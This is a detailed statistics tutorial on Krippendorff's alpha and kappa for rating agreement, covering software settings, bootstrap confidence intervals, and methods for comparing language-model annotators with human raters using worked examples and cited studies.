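Interval alpha assumes that the points are equally spaced, so the step from 1 to 2 is as big as the step from 4 to 5. You can rarely prove this for a rating scale, but the assumption is at least explicit, and the distances stay the same when the labels change. When severity ratings are lopsided, equal spacing may be easier to defend than ordinal distances that put 2 and 5 close together. Hughes also shows that when ratings follow a bell curve, interval alpha is the intraclass correlation, a standard measure of the share of variation in ratings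 that comes from real differences between items.

Quadratic weighted kappa is Cohen's kappa with these squared differences. Lippincott's *Source code for nltk.metrics.agreement*, part of a widely used Python toolkit for language processing, includes both weighted kappa and alpha. The two coefficients hardly differ when both raters' scores have similar distributions. Gwet (2026), in *Weighted Chance-corrected Agreement Coefficients*, gets 0.8922 for kappa and 0.8926 for alpha with quadratic weights on 100 items.

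The gap grows when one rater scores consistently higher than the other. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, had a language model score how specific students' study goals were, from 0 to 2, and compared it with expert scores on ten conversations. The model matched the experts on three and scored one point too high on the other seven. Interval alpha was 0.222. The other coefficients, calculated from the same ten pairs, give quite different impressions:

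| Data | Nominal alpha | Ordinal alpha | Interval alpha | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Set B | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Ten pairs from Fang and colleagues | −0.14 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

Kappa is higher in the last row for the same reason it was higher with the strict and lenient raters in the previous section. A study that reports alpha for agreement between humans but quadratic weighted kappa for agreement between the model and humans can therefore make the model look better than it is.

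All seven errors go in the same direction, which can't be seen from either number. This is the most useful thing to know here because a consistent error may be easy to correct. Fang and colleagues found the pattern by looking at the pairs. They concluded that their instructions probably didn't define specificity well enough, and after several rounds of revision alpha reached 0.894.

### Software settings that change the result

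The most common risk is a default setting that doesn't fit the data. Several packages, including Evalica, Lippincott's code and two R packages documented in Lemon's *kripp.alpha* and Staudt's *Compute Krippendorff's Alpha*, treat labels as nominal unless the user changes the setting. With that default, Set A gives an alpha of 0.05.

Other packages assume interval data by default, including the R package in *Measuring Agreement Using Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient* (Hughes, 2022) and an older Python function that the annotation company LightTag quotes in *Simpledorff*. This default can make alpha misleading when the numbers stand for unordered categories. If 1 is "insult", 2 is "spam" and 3 is "medical advice", interval alpha treats insults as closer to spam than to medical advice. On Krippendorff's dataset, which is nominal, the wrong default would raise alpha from 0.743 to 0.849. The example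 call in *Fast Krippendorff* (Castro, 2017) doesn't specify a level of measurement, so people who copy it may not notice that they have to choose one.

Choosing "ordinal" in a software package doesn't always produce Krippendorff's ordinal alpha. Hughes's package uses squared differences for ordinal data, so its result equals interval alpha, and the manual warns that users may need to supply their own distances. Gwet's R package has ordinal weights that depend on the number of ranks between two labels but not on how often raters used each label. On Krippendorff's dataset, Krippendorff's ordinal alpha is 0.815, Hughes's version is 0.849 and Gwet's is 0.834. A paper that reports "ordinal alpha" should name the software and the distances it used.

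Text labels cause a worse problem, because software may sort them alphabetically. Staudt's package converts text to numbers with an R function that sorts alphabetically by default. If the five ratings are "very low", "low", "medium", "high" and "very high", the alphabetical order is high, low, medium, very high, very low. Set A's ordinal alpha then falls from 0.81 to −0.09, and Set B's rises from 0.24 to 0.95, because "very high" and "very low" become neighbours. A 1–10 scale stored as text has a similar problem, because 10 sorts straight after 1. Converting the labels to numbers yourself, in the right order, avoids this.

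Packages also differ in the table layout they require. Lemon's and Staudt's take one row per rater, while Hughes's takes one row per item. If the table is the wrong way round, the software measures whether each rater gives the same score to every reply, and Set A's ordinal alpha is −0.06.

When all the labels are the same, Lippincott's code and Evalica both return 1 instead of reporting that alpha is undefined.

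You can quickly catch many of these errors by running Krippendorff's 12 items through the software and comparing the results with those in Lemon's documentation: 0.743 for nominal, 0.815 for ordinal and 0.849 for interval. This test won't catch alphabetical sorting, because its labels are already numbers, so you also need to print the category order in your own data.

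## How precise an alpha value is

Suppose two raters label the same 100 replies, use "yes" and "no" about equally often, and agree on 68. Their alpha is 0.36. On another 100 replies they might well have agreed on 60 or 76, which would have given an alpha of 0.20 or 0.52. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate. If you repeated the study many times, about 95% of these ranges should contain the alpha for the whole population of replies. The share that actually do is called the coverage.

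### How many items it takes

With two raters and evenly mixed yes/no labels, the interval is roughly

alpha ± 1.96 × √((1 − alpha²) / number of items)

At an alpha of 0.36, the interval is ±0.18 with 100 items and ±0.06 with 1,000. Halving its width takes four times as many items.

Rare labels make the interval much wider. These are large-sample approximations for two raters and an alpha of 0.36:

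| Items | Half the labels are "yes" | 5% of the labels are "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.18 | ±0.40 |
| 300 | ±0.11 | ±0.23 |
| 1,000 | ±0.06 | ±0.13 |
| 3,000 | ±0.03 | ±0.07 |

The ±0.40 is only a rough guide. A hundred replies would have about ten "yes" labels, and changing one of them can move alpha by 0.4, as in the rare-label example. As a rule of thumb, ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules* recommends a sample large enough for each category to produce at least five agreements by chance. If 5% of labels are "yes", two raters would both say "yes" by chance on one reply in 400, so the rule requires 2,000 replies.

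Adding raters also narrows the interval. If five raters label each reply, and unanimous, 4-1 and 3-2 splits are equally common, alpha is 0.33 and 100 replies give an interval of about ±0.10. Two raters with the same alpha would give ±0.18.

### Resampling whole items

For real data, the usual method is the bootstrap, which treats the dataset as if it were the population. From a dataset of 100 items, you draw 100 at random with replacement, so some items come up more than once and others not at all. Each item keeps all its labels. You then recompute alpha on the new set, including expected disagreement, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting alphas is the 95% confidence interval. Hayes and Krippendorff see little gain beyond about 10,000 repetitions, and more repetitions can't make up for having too few items.

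Resampling items can give an impossible upper limit for alpha when there are very few items. Hughes (2022), in *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient*, resampled the items in Krippendorff's 12-item dataset and got an interval from 0.459 to 1.000 around the alpha of 0.743. The true alpha can't be 1, because then the raters would never disagree, and they disagreed on three items. About 3% of resamples leave out all three, which is enough to push the upper limit to 1.

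Rare labels cause a similar problem. If only two of 100 replies have any "yes" labels, about 13% of resamples contain neither reply, and alpha is undefined in those resamples. A paper should report how many resamples this affected and what the software did with them.

### Krippendorff's own algorithm

Krippendorff recommends a different procedure, which many software packages use. *Bootstrapping Distributions for Krippendorff's Alpha for coding predefined units* (Krippendorff, 2006) describes an algorithm that resamples pairs of labels. The 12-item dataset has 55 pairs of labels on the same item, 12 of them mismatched. The algorithm starts with an alpha of 1 and draws 55 pairs at random from this list. For each mismatched pair, it subtracts an amount that depends on how far apart the two labels are. It repeats this 20,000 times, always using the original value of expected disagreement.

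The 55 pairs aren't independent. Six of them come from item 6, where all four raters chose different categories, and a new sample without an item like that would lack all six disagreements. The algorithm treats the six pairs as unrelated, so its intervals are too narrow, and this gets worse as the number of raters per item grows.

In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five raters judged from 40 newspaper articles how likely a political candidate was to win, giving 159 ratings that form 239 pairs. Ordinal alpha was 0.76, and resampling pairs gave a confidence interval from 0.708 to 0.808. An approximation to resampling whole articles, using interval-scale instead of ordinal distances on the same ratings, gives roughly 0.66 to 0.85, about twice as wide.

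Simulations confirm the problem. In *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (2016), Zapf, Castell and colleagues generated datasets with a known alpha and checked how often the confidence interval contained it. With 100 items, the intervals from Krippendorff's algorithm had a median coverage of 60%. Hughes got 74% in simulations for a 2021 paper.

Resampling whole items did much better. Zapf and colleagues tested it in 81 scenarios, with 50 to 200 items, three to ten raters and two to five categories. Coverage was close to 95%, and closest with 200 items. They didn't simulate data with one category much more common than the others, so their results are weaker evidence about rare labels such as "harmful".

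Hughes's 2021 paper kept expected disagreement fixed and reported good coverage. The 2022 paper found that doing so makes intervals far too narrow on small datasets, because alpha is a ratio and both of its parts vary from sample to sample. Recomputing expected disagreement helped a lot, but coverage was still too low. These simulations used only 4 to 16 items, which probably explains why the results look worse than those of Zapf and colleagues.

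For small datasets, Hughes recommends a jackknife, which leaves out one item at a time and builds the interval from how much the estimate changes. Its coverage was close to 95%. On the 12 items, it gives an interval of 0.228 to 0.951 around a slightly different estimate of 0.756. With plenty of data, the choice of method makes little difference. On a year of daily readings from seven air-pollution monitors, the jackknife gave 0.835 to 0.880 and the bootstrap with fixed expected disagreement gave 0.841 to 0.875.

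Resampling pairs rather than items also matters much less when each item has only two labels, such as a model's label and a majority label. Each item then has one pair, so drawing pairs is the same as drawing items.

The method depends on the software and its settings. In Staudt's R package, the "bootstrap" option runs Krippendorff's algorithm and the "bootnp" option runs a non-parametric bootstrap. Both are off by default. The manual for Hughes's package, *Package 'krippendorffsalpha'*, recommends the jackknife for smaller samples.

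Some researchers write their own bootstrap that resamples single labels. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) does this to measure how consistently a model labels texts over repeated runs. The same label can then be drawn twice for one item, and if the software counts both copies, they always match. With two raters, about half the pairs in a resample would be a label paired with its own copy. The distortion is smaller with many model runs, but resampling whole items avoids it.

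### Why "significantly above zero" is a weak test

Papers sometimes report that alpha is significantly greater than zero, but with enough items, almost any positive alpha is. For example, if two raters label 1,000 replies, split evenly between two labels, and agree on 53.5% of them, their alpha is 0.07. That is significantly above zero, although they could have agreed on about 50% by flipping coins.

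Hayes and Krippendorff call this test irrelevant to reliability. Ruling out pure chance doesn't show whether the disagreement is small enough to tolerate when using the labels. They prefer to choose a minimum acceptable alpha and estimate the probability, q, that the true alpha is below it. The estimate of q is the share of bootstrap results below that minimum.

In the newspaper example, q was 0.947 for a minimum of 0.80, so the ratings very likely fall short of that standard. For a minimum of 0.70, q was only 0.0125. But these figures come from resampling pairs. Resampling whole articles gives a wider interval, with roughly a one in ten chance that alpha is below 0.70, which makes the ratings much harder to rely on. You can still use Krippendorff's q if you compute it from resampled items.

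A q below 0.025 is equivalent to a 95% interval whose lower limit is above the minimum. For example, two raters with an alpha of 0.75 on evenly mixed labels need about 240 items before the lower limit passes a minimum of 0.667.

### Comparing two alphas from the same items

Suppose the company tests two models against the majority labels on the same 400 replies, half of them harmful. Model A differs from the majority label on 120 replies and has an alpha of 0.40. Model B differs on 100 and has an alpha of 0.50. Their intervals are about 0.31 to 0.49 and 0.42 to 0.58. These overlap a good deal, but it may still be possible to tell the models apart.

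Whether we can tell models A and B apart depends on how many of their mistakes are on the same replies. If both models get the same 90 replies wrong, A alone is wrong on another 30 and B alone on another 10. The difference in alpha is 0.10, with an interval of about 0.04 to 0.16, so B is better. If they share only 30 mistakes, A alone is wrong on 90 and B alone on 70. The difference is still 0.10, but its interval is about −0.02 to 0.22, so B may not be better. Each model's own interval is the same in both cases.

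Hard replies tend to be hard for both models, so their alphas usually rise and fall together from one sample to the next. Comparing a separate interval for each alpha ignores this. Intervals that don't overlap do show a difference, but the alphas may still differ when the intervals overlap.

A paired bootstrap tests whether two alphas computed on the same items differ. You draw a sample of items with replacement, compute both alphas on it and subtract one from the other. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences is the 95% confidence interval, and if it excludes zero, the difference is significant at the 5% level. The same method works for comparing model-human alpha with human-human alpha, though testing whether a model can replace a rater needs more than this.

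Vanbelle and Albert, in *A bootstrap method for comparing correlated kappa coefficients*, apply the method to two depression questionnaires that 50 patients took. Compared with a medical diagnosis, one questionnaire had a kappa of 0.54 and the other 0.75, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.14). In their simulations with three equal kappas and 50 to 100 items, the test wrongly found a difference 5.6% to 8.9% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A difference whose confidence interval only just excludes zero on a small dataset is therefore weak evidence.

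### Items that come in groups

All of this assumes that the items are independent, which Hayes and Krippendorff list as a requirement. Often they aren't. Suppose raters judge whether 200 summaries are accurate, with ten summaries for each of 20 articles. If one article is confusing, raters will probably disagree about most of its summaries. Resampling individual summaries treats these disagreements as unrelated, so the interval comes out too narrow.

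The size of the error depends on how strongly disagreements are correlated among summaries of the same article. If the correlation is 0.3, the 200 summaries contain about as much information as 54 independent ones, and the correct interval is nearly twice as wide. Resampling whole articles, with all their summaries and labels, accounts for this correlation. With only 20 articles, though, the small-sample problems that Hughes found are likely to return. *Comparing dependent kappa coefficients obtained on multilevel data* gives a method for comparing several kappas on grouped data when there are few subjects.

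*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) handles grouping well. Its 46 paid annotators graded how well documents answered search queries, on a scale from 0 to 4. They gave 7,080 grades to 2,268 documents, but the documents came from only 292 queries, so the researchers resampled queries to estimate the uncertainty in alpha. Alpha with interval distances was 0.571, with a confidence interval from 0.535 to 0.604.

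That is a fairly precise estimate of a modest level of agreement. Even the upper limit is below 0.667, the lower of the usual cut-offs, so the low value probably isn't due to an unlucky choice of queries. Grading more queries would narrow the interval but wouldn't make the annotators agree more. The researchers instead rely on the average of at least three grades per document.

If the same five crowdworkers label everything, every resample of items or queries contains the same five people, so the resulting interval doesn't show how alpha would change with five others. A simple check is to leave out one rater at a time and recompute alpha. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* reports an alpha between 0.554 and 0.581 whichever annotator is left out. That is unsurprising with 46 annotators, but on a panel of five, one careless person can affect four of the ten pairs on every item.

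## Choosing what to compare the model with

To calculate model-human alpha, you need to decide which human labels to compare the model with. Researchers choose these labels in four ways, which can give very different alphas for the same model.

The simplest approach is to compare the model with one rater at a time and average the alphas. You can use the average to judge whether the model agrees with a typical rater as well as the raters agree with one another. You can also compare the model with the majority label to see how closely it would reproduce the labels you plan to use.

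The other two ways include the model as a rater. Adding it to the panel and computing alpha for the whole group shows whether the group becomes more or less consistent. Swapping it in for each rater in turn and averaging the results shows whether it could replace a person without changing how well the panel agrees.

### Five alphas from one panel

Suppose five raters label a large set of replies, half of them harmful. Each rater gives the right label 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two raters agree when both are right (64% of replies) or both are wrong (4%), so they disagree on 32%. Expected disagreement is 0.5, so human-human alpha is 1 − 0.32/0.5 = 0.36.

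Here is how three different models would score with this panel:

| Comparison | Model is always right | Model is right 80% of the time | Model flips a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-human alpha, for reference | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Model against one rater, averaged | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Model against the majority of five | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Model added to the panel | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
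| Model swapped in for one rater | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

A model that is always right differs from each rater on 20% of replies, so its alpha against each rater is 0.60. On average, no model can score higher against these raters, because it can't predict their individual mistakes. The majority label from five raters is right on 94% of replies, so the same model gets an alpha of 0.88 against it.

Adding the model to the panel of five humans gives ten human pairs, which disagree 32% of the time, and five pairs that include the model, which disagree 20% of the time. The average over all fifteen pairs is 28%, so alpha is 0.44. Replacing one human with the model instead leaves six human pairs and four that include the model, which gives an alpha of 0.46.

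A model that never makes a mistake can look excellent, with an alpha of 0.88, or poor, with an alpha of 0.44, depending on what it is compared with. Many papers mention this choice only briefly.

The model that is right 80% of the time is in effect a sixth rater. Its alpha is 0.36 in three of the comparisons, the same as the human-human alpha, and 0.53 against the majority label. The coin-flipping model's alpha is zero against one rater or the majority label, but above 0.20 on the mixed panels, because most of the pairs there are still between two humans. An alpha from a mixed panel therefore means little without the human-human alpha for comparison.

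If everyone labels every item and the model says "yes" about as often as the humans do, you can convert one result into another. With m human raters,

alpha with the model swapped in = human-human alpha + (2/m) × (model-rater alpha − human-human alpha)

where model-rater alpha is the average from comparing the model with one rater at a time. For a model added to the panel, replace 2/m with 2/(m + 1). An alpha on a mixed panel is above human-human alpha only when the model agrees with the raters better than they agree with one another. Comparing the model with one rater at a time shows that gap at full size, so it is usually the best of the four to report.

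If each crowdworker labelled only a few replies, a separate alpha for each worker would be mostly noise. Instead, you can compute one alpha over a table in which each row pairs one human label with the model's label for the same reply. A reply with five labels takes up five rows, so the confidence interval should come from resampling replies, not rows.

### Don't put model-majority alpha next to human-human alpha

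A majority label is more reliable than one person's label because the raters' individual mistakes partly cancel out. Model-majority alpha compares the model with the majority label, while human-human alpha compares individual raters with each other. So if the two alphas are equal, the model is usually worse than the humans.

On the panel above, a model that is right 70% of the time gets an alpha of 0.35 against the majority label, almost the same as the human-human alpha of 0.36. A paper could report that the model had reached human-level agreement, although it makes 50% more mistakes than any of the five raters. Against one rater at a time, the model's alpha is 0.24.

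You can use the majority label fairly by leaving out one rater, taking the majority of the others, and comparing both the model and the left-out rater with it, then repeating this for each rater. With five raters, the remaining four will sometimes tie 2-2, and you can break these ties at random. On this panel, a left-out rater gets 0.48 and the model that is always right gets 0.79.

Leaving the rater out matters because comparing raters with a majority that includes their own labels biases the comparison in favour of the humans. The raters get 0.63, while an equally good sixth rater would get 0.53.

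*Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports a case where the choice of comparison changes whether the model or the humans score higher. In the MNLI dataset, five people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Human-human alpha was 0.70, and alpha between the majority label and the model Claude Sonnet 3 was 0.72, so the model looks slightly better than the humans. But on average, the human labels matched the majority 88% of the time, and the model's labels matched it 82% of the time. The 88% is a little high because each person's own vote counts toward the majority, but both percentages measure agreement with the majority label.

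Labels that raters settle on by discussion cause the same problem. Kunilovskaya and colleagues compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with the labels their raters agreed on after discussion and got an alpha of 0.606, against 0.585 between humans. They then made what they call a more symmetric comparison, using the labels from before any discussion. Alpha was almost unchanged at 0.602, but the model's raw agreement fell from 79.9% to 74.8%, below the 79.2% between humans. The model may be about as consistent as a human on this task, but these figures don't show that it is better.

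Model-majority alpha is still useful if the company will use the majority label, for example to decide which replies to delete. It needs to be compared with a human alpha measured in the same way.

Nakamura and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing each model with each of their three raters and averaging the results. In the seven political science studies where the humans agreed best, human-human alpha averaged 0.61, and every model but the oldest had an average alpha with the humans between 0.47 and 0.64. Both figures measure agreement with single raters, so it's fair to say that the best models did about as well as another person would have.

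### Adding the model to the panel

Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, had five language models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS, two large AI conferences. They added each model's scores to those from the papers' own reviewers, about four per paper, and computed ordinal alpha with and without the model.

Among the human reviewers for ICLR, alpha averaged 0.34 over five years. Adding GPT-5 raised it to 0.36, while adding DeepSeek-V3 instead lowered it to 0.14. Żurawicki and colleagues conclude that GPT-5's scores fit the panel better than an extra human reviewer's would. This reasoning is sound because adding another typical reviewer would leave alpha unchanged on average. The gains from GPT-5 were small, between 0.004 and 0.027, but they occurred in all five years, which makes luck a less likely explanation. On NeurIPS papers, adding GPT-5 raised alpha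 noticeably in two years and barely changed it in the other three.

DeepSeek's alpha with a single reviewer was probably below zero. By the formula above, adding a model that had an alpha of zero with every reviewer would have lowered the panel's alpha from 0.34 to about 0.21. DeepSeek lowered it further because it gave nearly every paper an 8. Those scores don't show which papers are better, and they add disagreement with reviewers who scored lower.

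The paper's main results table lists 0.14 as DeepSeek's agreement with the human reviewers, but most of the pairs used to compute it don't involve DeepSeek. Someone who skips the appendix could easily mistake the number for weak but positive agreement between DeepSeek and the reviewers.

### Swapping the model in and testing for equivalence

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* replaces one human on the panel at a time with a language model and tests whether alpha stays the same. An ordinary significance test can't establish this, because it may miss a difference when there are too few data. In an equivalence test, you first choose a margin, the largest difference you are willing to ignore, and then check whether the data rule out a bigger difference in either direction.

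The researchers tried this with GPT-4o mini on 100 items from each of two datasets. MovieLens contains people's ratings of films from 1 to 5. In PolitiFact, crowdworkers rated the truth of politicians' statements about COVID-19 on a three-level scale.

They replaced each rater's labels with the model's, only on the items that rater had labelled. They estimated the uncertainty with a paired bootstrap. To set the margin, they measured how much alpha differed between two separate groups of humans who had labelled the same items, and took a fraction of that difference. As a control, they repeated everything with random labels in place of the model's.

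| | MovieLens | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| Raters in the group | 19 | 43 |
| Human-human alpha | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha with the model swapped in | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha with random labels swapped in | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| p-value for the model | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| p-value for random labels | 0.505 | 0.092 |

A p-value below 0.05 means that the swap made no difference larger than the margin. The model therefore passed on MovieLens and failed on PolitiFact. According to the paper, this is because rating films mostly takes an understanding of common tastes, while fact-checking takes knowledge and evidence, and because the model avoided the "true" and "false" ends of the scale.

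The PolitiFact result is poor evidence for that claim, though the claim may be true. Alpha hardly changed when the model replaced a human. Random labels lowered it by only 0.008, about a quarter of the margin, and came closer to passing than the model did. Since random labels nearly passed the test, we can't learn much about the model from its failure.

The main reason is the size of the group, because the effect of one swap is inversely proportional to the number of raters, as the paper derives. On a panel of five like the one above, swapping in a model that flips coins lowers alpha from 0.36 to 0.22. On a panel of 43 equally good raters, it lowers alpha only from 0.36 to 0.34. The paper chooses the group size at which the effect of a swap levels off, which makes the test steadier but also makes a bad model harder to detect. A small panel is better for judging whether a model is any good,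 and comparing the model with one rater at a time is better still.

The margin is also unstable because it depends on how much the alphas of two groups of humans happen to differ. If the alphas are almost equal, the margin is close to zero and even a good model will fail. Over ten runs on PolitiFact, the margin had a standard deviation of 0.030, nearly as large as the margin itself.

The p-values have a separate problem because they come from a t-test that counts each bootstrap sample as a data point. Drawing more samples therefore lowers the p-value even though nobody has labelled anything new. A simpler method is to compute a 90% paired bootstrap interval for the difference between the two alphas and check that the whole interval lies inside the margin. The margin should be chosen before looking at the model's results.

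Swapping the model in for a bad rater can also make a mediocre model look good. Suppose four of the five raters are right 80% of the time and the other flips a coin. Human-human alpha is 0.22. If a model that is right 65% of the time replaces the coin-flipper, alpha rises to 0.29, although the model is worse than each of the other four raters. Reporting the result for each replaced rater, as well as the average, helps reveal this problem.

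### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a test for deciding whether a model can replace human raters. They argue that agreement statistics describe how consistent a group is, while the real question is how the model compares with each member of the group. Their test doesn't use alpha. For labels in categories, it works like this:

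1. Leave out one rater. For each item, work out what share of the remaining raters gave the same label as the model, and what share gave the same label as the rater you left out.
2. Give the model a point if its share is at least as high as the rater's. Give the rater a point if their share is at least as high as the model's. In a tie, both get a point.
3. Work out the percentage of items on which each got a point, and subtract an allowance, called epsilon, from the rater's percentage. Use a paired t-test to check whether the model's percentage is significantly higher than what is left.
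4. Repeat this for each rater and correct for having run several tests. If the model beats at least half of the raters, it passes.

Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items. For ratings on a scale, they replace the share of matching raters with a measure of how far a rating is from the others' ratings.

On the panel above, the model that is always right would get a point on 99% of replies, and the left-out rater would get one on 84%. The model would easily pass with 100 replies, even without an allowance.

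Epsilon allows for a model being worth using even if it is slightly worse than a person, since it is cheaper and faster. Calderon and colleagues suggest an epsilon of 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained workers, and 0.1 for crowdworkers or whenever the raters are unreliable.

These allowances are more generous than they sound. Suppose the raters are right 80% of the time and there are enough replies. With an epsilon of 0.1, a model that is right only 68% of the time would pass. With an epsilon of 0.2, a model that is right 55% of the time would pass, which is barely better than flipping a coin. A paper that uses the test should therefore report its epsilon and also the result for an epsilon of zero.

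Calderon and colleagues tested six language models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one version of the prompt. Results often varied within a dataset. For instance, every model they could test on images of skin lesions passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape.

The test is less reliable when one label dominates. In one dataset, experts scored the factual consistency of summaries from 1 to 5, and 89% of the scores were 5. Mistral, a small open model, was the only model that gave 5s about as often, and the only one that passed. Yet across all four qualities the experts scored, its correlation with their scores was just 0.12. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight, but alpha already handles this case well, as the comparison with AC1 showed.

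The test also favors majority opinions, and Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible model, by their measure, always gives the majority label. On a question like whether a joke is offensive, the person in the minority may have noticed something the others missed, but a model that agreed with that person would score lower. Calderon and colleagues propose a version of the test that gives minority opinions more weight.

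*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) used both swapping and the alternative annotator test to see whether language models could grade German students' written answers in economics and medicine. Between two and five people had graded each answer. For 91 of 103 grading criteria, the best combination of model and prompt could replace a human without lowering alpha, and for 90, a model passed the alternative annotator test.

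The two results are reassuringly close, but both are probably somewhat optimistic, because Baumartz and colleagues tried about 50 combinations of model and prompt on each task, and the best of 50 will owe some of its success to luck. To check how much, you could choose the combination using half of the answers and test it on the other half.

Human agreement is also so low on some criteria that a model can easily match it. When raters judged whether an answer about energy-saving nudges reached a clear conclusion, human-human alpha was 0.035, so even a model that graded at random could replace one of them without changing alpha much. Baumartz and colleagues say that maintaining alpha shows only that a model fits in with the group, not that its grades are right.

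### Can a model count as a rater?

Some researchers think that alpha shouldn't include a model at all. Elangovan and colleagues list three conditions that Krippendorff sets for using an agreement coefficient to measure reliability:

- The raters repeat the same process independently, with the same instructions and the same items.
- The raters are interchangeable.
- Nobody knows the correct answers.

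They argue that a model breaks the condition that raters be interchangeable, because everyone treats the human labels as the truth. They also argue that humans and models make different kinds of mistakes. A tired person might click the wrong button on one reply and not on the next, while a model that misunderstands sarcasm will misunderstand it every time.

Alpha can be the same whether a model's mistakes are random or systematic. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of replies. One makes its mistakes at random. The other gets every sarcastic reply wrong and all the others right. Sarcastic replies are a fifth of the data, and half of them are harmful. On the panel above, both models get exactly the same alpha in all four comparisons. But if the company uses the second model, it will leave up every sarcastic reply that is harmful and delete every one that is harmless.

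The difference also matters if you plan to combine labels. Five people who make independent mistakes produce a majority label that is better than any of theirs, but running the same model five times mostly repeats its mistakes. When Elangovan and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 3 twenty times on each MNLI item, the alpha among its answers was 0.96. Yet its most common answer differed from the humans' on 11% of the items where all five humans had agreed, and on 20% of such items in SNLI, a similar dataset. Most of these mistakes can't be random, or taking the most common of twenty answers would have removed them.

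So the objection is right about the kind of errors. It is less convincing as a reason to give up alpha.

Alpha was meant for cases where nobody knows the correct answers. Of the four designs, this is mainly a problem for the one that treats the majority label as the truth. With that design, it makes more sense to measure how many harmful replies the model misses and how many harmless ones it flags. Comparing the model with one rater at a time is much closer to what Krippendorff had in mind, because neither side counts as correct.

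You can test whether the model is interchangeable with a human without assuming that it is. A model that is consistently stricter or more lenient than the humans gets a lower alpha, as DeepSeek did with its 8s. An alpha as high as the humans' own doesn't prove that the model is interchangeable with them, but a much lower alpha is good evidence that it isn't.

Humans aren't fully interchangeable either. Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite research showing that people's backgrounds and political attitudes affect what they label as offensive or sexist. A panel of laypeople can also make the same mistake on every dangerous medical answer, as in the painkiller example. If systematic errors ruled out using alpha, they would rule it out for many human panels too.

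There is also some evidence that models and humans find the same items hard. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 models label each text and measured how divided the models were, on a scale from 0 (all agree) to 0.5 (evenly split). In the studies where humans agreed more, the average was 0.075 on texts where the three humans were unanimous and 0.250 on texts where they weren't. The gap was about as large in the other studies. Crowdworkers also disagreed more on the texts that divided the researchers.

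This is a partial answer because it measures only how often models disagree with one another. If all 13 models misread the same sarcastic text in the same way, they would count as unanimous, so this measure would not reveal the sarcasm problem, just as alpha does not.

You can look for systematic errors in the model directly by reading the items that every human labeled the same way and the model labeled differently. On the panel above, all five raters are wrong together on about one reply in 3,000, so nearly all of these disagreements would be the model's mistakes. If the items have something in common, such as sarcasm or a particular dialect, you have found a systematic error that none of the four comparisons would have shown.

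## How far low human agreement limits a model's score

A model can score higher than the agreement between humans, which many papers treat as the limit. When two people label the same reply differently, a model can't match both of them, but across all replies it can still match each of them more often than they match each other. On the panel in the previous section, where every rater was right 80% of the time, human-human alpha was 0.36 and a model that was always right got 0.60 against one rater.

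Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, tried to find the origin of the claim that human agreement sets an upper limit on a system's performance. They quote six papers that state it, some by leading researchers in language processing. None of the six cites a source, and neither Boguslav and Cohen nor a professional literature search service could find one. They also found six papers reporting 20 systems that beat human agreement, on tasks from picking out terms in clinical notes to detecting lies in data from real trials.

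Some of those 20 are weaker evidence than they look. Most of the papers measured the system with an F1 score, which combines the share of positive items it found with the share of its positive answers that were right. F1 doesn't correct for chance, so a system's F1 can be higher than the humans' kappa even if the system is worse than the humans. Boguslav and Cohen defend the comparison, arguing that chance agreement is close to zero in tasks like marking names in a text, which makes the two measures nearly equal. Their argument doesn't apply to ordinary yes/no labelling.

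The claim that human agreement caps model performance has persisted. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, list university lectures and 15 papers from 2017 to 2021 that repeat it, including one of Richie's own. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a survey of agreement measures, calls it a long-held assumption that newer results challenge. But *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) describes human annotations as "a clear upper bound on achievable performance".

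*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.17 between a human expert and a second human on 90 items, and claims that this "caps everything". But every model it tested agreed with the expert slightly more than the second human did, which is a counterexample. The paper's claim that nobody can validate a judge against labels that people can't reproduce is better supported, but that is a different problem from a limit on the score.

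### Deriving the ceiling for yes/no labels

For any item, let p be the share of all possible raters who would say yes. The algebra is easier with s = 2p − 1, which is 1 when everyone would say yes, 0 when raters would divide evenly and −1 when everyone would say no. For the sleeping pills reply, p is 0.6, so s is 0.2.

Two random raters differ on an item with probability 2p(1 − p), which equals (1 − s²)/2. If "yes" and "no" are equally common in the whole dataset, expected disagreement is 0.5. Putting both into the formula for alpha gives

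human-human alpha = average of s²

The model has to give one label per item without knowing which rater it will face. Its best choice is the label that more of the possible raters would give. It then differs from a random rater only when that rater takes the minority view, which happens with probability (1 − |s|)/2, where |s| is s without its minus sign. If the model also says "yes" half the time, expected disagreement is again 0.5, and

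ceiling against one rater = average of |s|

Since |s| is never more than 1, squaring it can't make it bigger, so the ceiling is never below human-human alpha. And the average of some squares is never less than the square of their average, so the ceiling is never above the square root of human-human alpha:

human-human alpha ≤ ceiling ≤ √(human-human alpha)

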